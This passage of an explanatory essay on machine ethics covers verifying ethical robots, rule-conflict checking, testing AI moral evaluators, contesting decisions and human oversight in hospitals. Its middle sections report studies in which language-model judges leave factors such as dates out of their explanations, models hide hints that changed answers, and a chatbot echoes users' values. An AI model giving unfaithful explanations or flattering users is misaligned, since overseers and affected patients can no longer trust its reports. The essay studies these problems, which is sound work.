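If the simulator wrongly predicts that the human will stop before the hole, the robot can satisfy the theorem while standing still and letting her fall. The ordering is also open to dispute. For example, it forbids the robot from moving too close to a human to avoid its own destruction, which Dennis and colleagues think might be acceptable. And because the theorem covers one choice at a time, a robot that chooses every half second could satisfy it each time but dither between two humans and rescue neither.

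The team also checked the engine together with a simulated robot and two humans on a small grid. One human never fell into the hole, while the other had about a 72% probability of falling in, because the robot always moved first to the same far corner, leaving the hole between it and the second human. The probability is exact for this grid but is a poor guide to what real robots would do.

### The cost of a proof

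In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues verified a later engine that ran on humanoid Nao robots and could propose its own plans. Software translated the engine's decision rules into a form the checker could use. The team checked three properties modelled on Asimov's laws. One allows the robot to choose the plan that is more dangerous for itself only if the alternative is worse for the human or for carrying out the human's order.

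| Plans compared | Extra assumptions | States in the model | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | 1,192 | 43 to 52 seconds |
| Three | None | Too many to finish | Stopped after a week |
| Three | Comparisons are consistent | 1,708,076 | 64 to 76 hours |

The main extra assumption is that if plan 1 is safer than plan 2 and plan 2 is safer than plan 3, then plan 1 is safer than plan 3. Without it, the checker also explores circular comparisons, in which the engine may select nothing. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that compares distances, but the proof depends on it. Bremner and colleagues considered three plans sufficient, although the robot in their experiments sometimes compared five.

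### Rules with exceptions

Many ethical requirements are instructions about what to do in a particular situation, not orderings of outcomes. The SLEEC framework, developed largely at the University of York, turns social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements into such rules. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give this example for a robot that assists a person at home:

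*When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.*

Lawyers, ethicists, users and others write such a rule by starting from a principle, here respect for autonomy, and choosing something the robot can detect to stand for it, such as spoken assent. An exception to a rule can have its own exception. *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements* (Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) describes a dressing robot that opens the curtains on request but refuses if the user is undressed, unless the user is highly distressed.

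Software translates the rules into a mathematical notation for timed events, and a model checker compares them in pairs. Two rules conflict if no robot could always obey both. They are redundant if obeying one always means obeying the other. The rule about falls conflicts with one that requires the robot to call emergency support within 2 minutes of a smoke alarm. If a fallen user refuses help and the alarm then sounds, the rule about falls forbids the required call.

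Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban on calling to 1 minute, which leaves time to respond to the alarm. But after that minute, the rule no longer stops the robot from calling against the user's wishes, even when there is no fire. Lifting the ban only when a smoke alarm sounds would better preserve the user's refusal. People still have to decide which repair is right after the checker finds the conflict.

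Another tool checks the whole set of rules against a list of things the robot must still be able to do. It revealed that the robot could never call for help for an unconscious person, because the rules banned calling without the person's assent. Applying the ban only when the person is responsive fixed the problem. This check comes closer to validation, but it catches a problem only if somebody has put the relevant requirement on the list.

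Getir Yaman and colleagues tested the pairwise checks on rules written mostly by five experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology:

| | Firefighting drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicting pairs | 8 | 3 |
| Redundant pairs | 22 | 6 |
| Rules checked against the robot's design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design broke | 1 | 1 |

The experts agreed that all the conflicts and redundancies were genuine, but the dressing robot's conflicts arose because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities. Finding such mistakes is useful, but it doesn't resolve a moral disagreement. The team could check only a few rules against the designs because many of the others involved capabilities the experts had imagined for future versions.

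### Who fills in the fields?

Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, want developers to use machine-checkable ethical properties throughout a model's training. So far they have written a short program that compares possible actions. Each action has yes/no fields, such as "deliberate lie" and "cause serious harm", and each property has a priority. Protection of life has priority 100, avoiding serious harm 90, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. Non-discrimination is a strict rule. The program compares two actions as follows:

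1. If only one action breaks a strict rule, choose the other.
2. Otherwise, count each action's violations at the highest priority and choose the action with fewer.
3. If the counts are equal, move to the next priority.
4. If they are equal at every priority, report that the properties cannot decide.

Suppose an attacker asks for someone's location. The truth would endanger a life, so the program chooses the lie. Nobody had to write an exception for lies that save lives, and the record still shows that the lie violates truthfulness.

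The comparison is easy to verify, but deciding what to enter in the fields is a hard moral question. If the hospital gives its last monitored bed to one patient, does it "endanger human life" by leaving another without monitoring? Does a 1% risk of death count, or only a 20% risk? The fields also don't record how many people are in danger. Suppose one action endangers one person and involves a lie, while another endangers a thousand people and involves no lie. Both have a "yes" for danger to life and serious harm, so the program follows its specification correctly when it compares them on truthfulness and chooses the action that endangers a thousand people.

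Drechsler and Plump acknowledge that a formally correct decision can be inappropriate if manipulative behaviour is mislabelled. A language model could fill in the fields, but the guarantee would cover only what happens after the model has made the difficult judgements. They consider it unrealistic to verify the inner workings of arbitrary language models with current techniques, and suggest proving properties of the parts around them. For example, engineers might prove that an agent never takes any action on a list of dangerous actions without a person's authorisation, although somebody would still have to write the list.

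### Consistent rules with a missing factor

Fuzzy logic replaces yes/no fields with degrees between 0 and 1, so an illness can be "severe" to a degree of 0.8. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (Dyoub and Lisi, 2025) applies it to MedEthEx's dilemma about a patient who refuses treatment. Its rules estimate the risk of physical harm from the severity of the illness and the patient's mental condition. A care robot accepts the refusal if the risk is low, tries again later if it is medium, and tries again immediately if it is high.

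For verification, the researchers converted the rules into a Petri net, a diagram that traces how one rule triggers another. They found no missing links, contradictions, loops or redundant rules. For validation, they compared the rules with a reference model that drew on domain experts. The reference included the long-term consequences of missing the medicine, which their own rules had omitted. After they added this factor, their model passed one numerical test and failed another, scoring 0.64 for "try again later" when the reference required more than 0.7.

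The reference model is also open to question. MedEthEx's ethicists would accept the religious patient's refusal of a life-saving antibiotic. Under the fuzzy rules, a severe illness and a good mental condition produce a medium risk, so the robot should try again later. The reference model gives the same answer. Neither the rules nor the reference model accounts for how autonomous the patient's decision is. A program can therefore match the judgments of one group of experts because it leaves out a factor that another group considers decisive.

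### Matching people's verdicts

Michael and Susan Anderson, two of MedEthEx's designers, proposed an ethical Turing test. As Dyoub and Lisi describe it, testers give a machine and an ethicist the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if a significant number of its answers match the ethicist's. The test can be run without settling which moral theory is correct, but someone has to choose the ethicist and the dilemmas. A small test is also imprecise. If an evaluator matches the ethicist in 18 of 20 randomly chosen cases, its true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 70% to 97%.

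Raw agreement can be misleading here too. If an evaluator and a clinician each approve 90% of proposed actions, they would agree on 82% of cases even if their verdicts were unrelated. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement with the same formula as CAPA, the measure of shared errors. If they actually agree on 90% of cases, kappa is only 0.44. Whether that is good depends partly on how well clinicians agree with one another. If two clinicians also reach only 0.44, the evaluator agrees with a clinician as well as a colleague would, and training it to agree more closely with one of them might only teach it that clinician's opinions.

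### Changing the words or the case

Testers don't need an answer key if they reword a case without changing its moral content. They might change the patients' names, list the options in a different order or replace "decline the request" with "turn the request down". The evaluator's verdict should stay the same, but in the MAEBE study, reversing the statements shifted most models' answers about harm.

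A language model can also change its verdict when the prompt is identical, so testers need to repeat the original wording as well as try new wordings. If an evaluator changes its verdict in 8% of reworded cases and 6% of exact repeats, the new wording probably accounts for only about two of the eight percentage points.

An evaluator that approves everything would pass every test that checks only whether its verdict stays the same when an irrelevant fact changes. Testers therefore also need pairs of cases in which one morally relevant difference, such as whether a patient has consented, should change the verdict. Choosing the pairs takes moral judgement. Changing a patient's age from 40 to 80 is irrelevant if the hospital gives everyone an equal chance of a bed, but may be relevant if it allocates beds by expected years of life.

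### Grading the reasoning

An evaluator can reach the right verdict for a bad reason. MoReBench addresses this by grading models' reasoning in 1,000 scenarios against more than 23,000 criteria, such as whether a model identifies the relevant considerations and weighs the trade-offs. A model can therefore get credit for noting that an option breaks a promise, whichever option it recommends.

In the benchmark's results, reported in 2025, models' scores in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they reasoned about morals. The models also favoured some moral theories, including utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. A hospital therefore shouldn't choose its evaluator from a general ranking of models. It also shouldn't use the 2025 scores to judge a model released since then.

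Even a high score covers only the model's written reasoning, so testers still need to change the facts it cites and check whether the verdict changes.

### Does a good answer show moral competence?

In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind argued that developers need tests of "moral competence" and shouldn't simply reward models for answers that sound morally appropriate. IBM's *The AI ethics illusion* describes the concern that a model trained on vast amounts of writing about fairness and harm can produce convincing moral language without reasoning about morality. For example, a model trained on many discussions of lying could explain why honesty matters but fail to recognise an unfamiliar form of deception.

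IBM also describes a study by Anthropic of more than 300,000 conversations with its chatbot Claude. Claude usually supported the user's values and often repeated the user's language about them. It strongly resisted them in about 3% of conversations. An evaluator with this habit might praise efficiency when a proposer presents a bed allocation as efficient, and compassion when the proposer presents the same allocation as compassionate. But a chatbot should often support a user's aims, so the study doesn't show that Claude would behave this way as an evaluator.

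Most of the outside experts whom IBM quotes share the concern. The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone says that language models predict plausible text and do not engage in moral reasoning. His conclusion needs more support, because the way a model was trained doesn't establish what it has learned to do. To predict a careful discussion of an unfamiliar case, a model might have to learn something about moral relevance. Experiments are needed to find out whether it has.

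Selmer Bringsjord, who helped to automate the doctrine of double effect, argues that moral reasoning requires formal versions of ethical theories, professional codes and laws. He also says he knows of no precise formalisation even of traffic laws. A system built on such formal versions would be easier to verify than a language model, but a person or another system would still have to describe each case to it correctly, as the yes/no fields in *Formal Raising* show.

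Another reply is that an evaluator can be useful without moral competence. Nigel Melville, who studies information systems, told IBM that AI can enrich people's understanding of moral decisions if they use it well. A model that only imitates moral discussion can still alert an ethics committee to an objection it had missed. The reply is weaker when the evaluator approves or blocks actions without human review, because imitation is most likely to fail in unfamiliar cases, and nobody may be there to notice.

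### Scoring what a system does

A test of actions gives a system less credit for sounding ethical. *EEFA* (Pallikala and Hariprasad, 2026), a rubric for AI agents, tells raters to judge an agent by its recorded actions and messages, not its stated intentions. In one task it describes, an agent extracts totals from a folder of invoices. One document contains unrelated personal information, and the task involves deleting a file. A good agent leaves the personal information alone, asks before deleting the file and records what it did.

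Raters score each criterion 0, 1 or 2, and the rubric converts the results into a score out of 10 for each of five areas. In the overall score, preserving people's control and avoiding harm count for 25% each, honesty for 20%, and privacy and accountability for 15% each. An agent that scores 0 on privacy and 10 in the other four areas would get 8.5 overall. A hospital would need to set a separate minimum score for privacy to keep such an agent away from patients' records.

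Pallikala and Hariprasad have not yet tried the rubric on a deployed system. They plan to test it on three agents, including AutoGPT and Claude Computer Use. They also plan to have two raters independently apply it to six existing benchmarks, with a target kappa of 0.70. They say the rubric would need revision if raters could not apply it consistently or if its five areas overlapped too much.

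## Explanation, challenge and responsibility

Even if the program has scored well in tests, a patient whom it refuses a bed may want to know why, dispute the decision and find out who is responsible for it. Designers often claim that separate evaluators make this possible because the system records every verdict.

### What a log can show

Suppose the hospital's gate vetoes any option with a score below 3 and then picks the highest total. For the three options scored earlier, the log would show that the fairness evaluator gave option A (the bed goes to whoever would benefit most) a 2, so the gate removed it. B, the lottery, then beat C, referral to a clinician, by 19 to 17. An auditor can rerun the rule without the veto and find that B still wins, because A's total was only 18. The fairness evaluator's objection therefore didn't change the result, although it looks decisive in the log.

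The auditor can be sure of this because the gate is an ordinary program. She can also retrace the steps of an evaluator that applies written rules, such as the governor's constraints or Jiminy's arguments. But if the fairness evaluator is a language model, the log contains only its score of 2 and an explanation it wrote, which may not describe what produced the score.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the answer and correctly describes how those factors led to it. If the evaluator writes that the benefit estimate disadvantages older patients, correcting the estimate should raise the score. If the length of a patient's file affected the score, the explanation should say so. Barez and colleagues had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on models that write out their reasoning. By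 its count, 21.7% relied on that reasoning as an account of how the model reached its answer, including 14 of the 35 papers on medical AI.

### Factors that explanations leave out

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) asked GPT-4o to choose the better of two answers to a question and give a reason. When labels dated the first answer to 2025 and the second to 1950, the model chose the first in 72% of 100 pairs. With the labels swapped and the answers unchanged, it chose the first in 42%. None of its explanations mentioned the dates.

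A larger study, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), tested six judges on factual answers and short stories. The table gives results for five of them. The shift is how many percentage points more often a judge chose the first text when the labels presented it as the newer one.

| Judge | Shift on answers | Explanations mentioning the date | Shift on stories | Explanations mentioning the date |
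|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
| Llama 70B | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |
| Gemma 27B | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |

Even a judge that explained its verdicts accurately wouldn't mention the date every time, since the labels changed only some verdicts. Gemma mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations, which could include every case where it mattered. GPT-4o never mentioned the date, even though it affected some of its verdicts. Conversely, on the factual answers, Qwen mentioned the writer's supposed ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although that label barely affected its choices. An auditor who searched the log for mentions of these labels would suspect Qwen of a bias it hardly showed and miss a real one in GPT-4o.

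These are older models, and they weren't judging moral cases. But across all the labels tested, the shifts were larger for stories than for factual answers, and the judges mentioned the labels less often. Moral cases also lack an answer key, so they may be closer to the stories.

Reasoning models vary widely in how often they acknowledge a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) planted hints in 498 multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the answer. The 12 open models tested acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases, depending on the model. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a log should save both. The exact rates are uncertain because different ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

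*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. That is reassuring for a long calculation. It is less reassuring for a fairness score on a bed allocation, which a model can probably give without writing anything first.

### Reasons for moral verdicts

Models can also agree with people about a case but give different reasons. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models judged 500 short moral cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the human majority in 88% or 89% of them. When people and models picked the principles that made an action wrong, their lists overlapped by 0.35 on average, where 1 means identical lists. People's lists overlapped with one another's by only 0.42, so ordinary human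 disagreement accounts for much of the gap. The three leading models' lists overlapped with one another's by 0.69, which suggests that a panel of these models might give a patient three similar sets of reasons.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that 86% of responses from 13 models appealed to abstract ethical principles, a style typical of about 20% of people. Some models used this style to justify choices that the researchers associated with simpler reasoning, such as following social rules. That mismatch depends on how the researchers classified the choices, since a person can follow a rule because of a deeply held principle. Still, an appeal to abstract principles in an evaluator's log is poor evidence that the evaluator considered the case carefully.

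The hospital should therefore keep everything the evaluator received for a disputed decision, along with the exact version of the model. An auditor can then change one fact and see whether the verdict changes. If the supplier has withdrawn that version, she can't run this test and may have only the written explanation.

### Contesting a refusal

*Contesting Artificial Moral Agents* (Aijaz, 2024) sets out five grounds, called the 5E framework after their initials, for disputing the decisions of an artificial moral agent, a machine said to make moral decisions. Suppose the program chooses option A and refuses Mrs Berg, who is 79, because another patient has a higher expected benefit.

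| Ground | What it covers | What Mrs Berg could argue |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | Bad consequences, or a breach of a right, duty or principle | Both patients needed monitoring equally, so they should have had equal chances |
| Epistemological | Wrong, missing, outdated or biased information | The program used a blood test from before her treatment |
| Explainable | A missing or inadequate explanation | The letter gives her score but not what would have changed the decision |
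| Empirical | Results that differ from what the designers intended | She deteriorated unobserved, which the program had rated unlikely |
| Evaluative | No way for people to give feedback, intervene or override | No clinician could stop the allocation before the other patient had the bed |

These arguments need different remedies. If the blood test is out of date, staff can correct the record and rerun the program within minutes. Her ethical argument challenges the hospital's policy, so a rerun would give the same answer. One case is weak evidence for her empirical argument. If the program estimated a 5% risk and was right, one in 20 such patients would still deteriorate, so she would need the records of many similar patients.

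The log could help her choose. If the fairness evaluator scored option A low and the other evaluators' scores outweighed it, she can cite the low score from the hospital's own system as a reason against option A.

Aijaz allows a challenge based on any valid ethical theory, so almost every allocation can be challenged. A utilitarian could object to the lottery as easily as Mrs Berg objects to option A, and the framework doesn't settle who should win or who should decide. The person making the challenge also assigns the numbers that rate how widely the harm spreads, from one individual to the whole world. Aijaz's example about scarce medical treatment leaves out the epistemological ground for a challenge, although an outdated record is probably the easiest thing for a patient to prove. Aijaz acknowledges that health care doesn't always leave time for an immediate challenge, so if Mrs Berg wins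 her appeal a week later, it may mainly benefit the next patient.

### Accepting responsibility in advance

Arkin's group tried to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe the responsibility advisor, a companion to the ethical governor. Before a mission, it takes the operator through five steps:

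1. Enter a name, military ID number and date of last training, which the system checks.
2. Select a mission that a commander has approved.
3. Read and accept each obligation to use force, one at a time, with related cases from the news.
4. Do the same for any prohibition that has changed since the training.
5. Type their name to accept responsibility for the mission.

Overriding the governor to make the robot fire takes two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior. The operator has to tick off each rule that the attack would break, and the system reports the override to higher authorities. One person can stop an attack instantly, without reading any explanation. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing.

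The design of the override looks dangerous because it reverses whatever the governor has decided. If an operator cancels an attack and the governor then withdraws its own permission, the override would turn that refusal into permission to fire, unless another part of the system cleared it first.

In the reported test, an experimenter acted as a new user and confirmed that the advisor displayed the right rules for two scenarios. Arkin and colleagues were still investigating whether people who used the advisor would follow the laws of war more closely.

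A typed name is evidence that an operator accepted responsibility, but she may have clicked through the rules without understanding them. The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that blaming a commander for an autonomous weapon's crimes would be unjust. Arkin and colleagues reply that the advisor makes the assignment of responsibility explicit. But an explicit assignment can still be unfair. If the perception system mistakes civilians for combatants, an operator who carefully read every rule may have had no way to prevent the attack.

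### "The panel decided"

In a hospital, the greater danger may be that nobody accepts responsibility. Truthdig's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an essay by a bioethicist, uses the term "responsibility laundering" for blaming the system to avoid being blamed. A panel makes this easier because the clinician can say that she followed the panel, the engineer can say that each evaluator met its specification, and the manager can say that the vote was two to one.

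Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that calling a system "autonomous" hides the people who set its permissions and approved its use. Harcourt argues in *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* that criticizing AI can also be a convenient way for people to avoid facing their own faults. If the hospital's program neglects older patients, for example, it may be doing what the managers chose.

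The Truthdig essay's remedy is a "human-of-record", a publicly named person who authorises what an AI agent may do, can stop it and answers for what it does. For a panel, the hospital would need to name someone responsible for the aggregation rule as well as for each evaluator, because the rule can determine the outcome even when every evaluator works as intended. The person responsible for the rule must have the authority to change it, because otherwise they would be blamed for outcomes they could not prevent.

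### Should anyone build artificial moral agents?

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) challenge the whole project of building such agents. They examine five reasons machine ethicists give for it: preventing harm, earning public trust, preventing immoral use, reasoning better than people do and learning about human morality. They want commercial development of these agents to stop until machine ethicists offer good reasons for it.

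Preventing harm is a weaker reason for using an ethical evaluator than it sounds, because a bedside alarm prevents harm without any moral reasoning. Public trust could be a disadvantage, since people who trust a "moral" machine may be less likely to ask who set its weights. The case for an ethical evaluator is stronger where ordinary safety engineering doesn't settle the choice, as when two patients need the same bed.

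One respondent in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019) calls van Wynsberghe and Robbins's conception too narrow, because it treats a machine with moral reasoning as if it were meant to be the equivalent of a human moral agent. The respondent has in mind only a machine that selects between options under constraints that people generally regard as moral. The hospital's fairness evaluator fits that description. This is a good defence of building such evaluators, but it makes the excuse "the panel decided" harder to accept, because a machine that only applies constraints can't relieve the people who chose them of responsibility.

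### Do people defer to moral advice from AI?

A clinician who reviews the program's decisions protects patients only if she is willing to disagree with them. Some people find AI advice at least as good as an expert's. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared advice from GPT-4 with advice from the *New York Times*'s ethics columnist. The 187 participants found the two about equally useful, and 57% preferred GPT-4's advice when they chose directly between them.

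The advice also influences what people decide. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) reports two studies with 1,925 participants, in which ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, though it did not affect every decision. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five influenced people's judgments even when it came without an argument. Attaching an explanation to a verdict may therefore do little to make a reviewer more critical.

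Other people are openly sceptical. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants the robot advised mentioned following it blindly. But people don't always know what influenced them, so their explanations may be unfaithful too.

Liu and Moore found in *Intuitive judgements towards artificial intelligence verdicts of moral transgressions* that people's willingness to act on an AI's moral verdict depended partly on whether it fitted their existing beliefs. A clinician may therefore be least likely to catch mistakes that fit her own beliefs.

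These experiments don't establish how much better a reviewer does if she judges a case before seeing the machine's verdict. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues, 2026), people judged two dilemmas and then read ChatGPT's arguments against their answers. More than 30% reversed their judgement in each dilemma, some perhaps for good reasons. Judging first evidently doesn't make people immune to influence, but it does leave a record of what they thought beforehand.

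Suppose the panel wrongly approves 100 allocations, and a clinician working independently would catch 80 of them. If she sees the panel's verdict first and accepts it half the time, she catches 40. In both cases, the log records that a clinician reviewed all 100. The hospital could measure the difference by hiding the verdict from her in a random sample of cases.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output and stop the system. They are also expected to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Organisations that use such systems must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

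These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date applies to uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, and the later one to AI in products already subject to EU safety law. A program that ranks emergency patients for a bed would probably have to comply by 2 December 2027. Medsker and Virmani see the delay and the withdrawal of a planned directive on AI liability as part of a regulatory retreat.

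The Act does not require overseers to judge a case before they see the system's output. A hospital might therefore have a clinician approve hundreds of allocations a night and claim that this complies. A regulator could test that claim by checking how long she spent on each case and how often she overruled the program.
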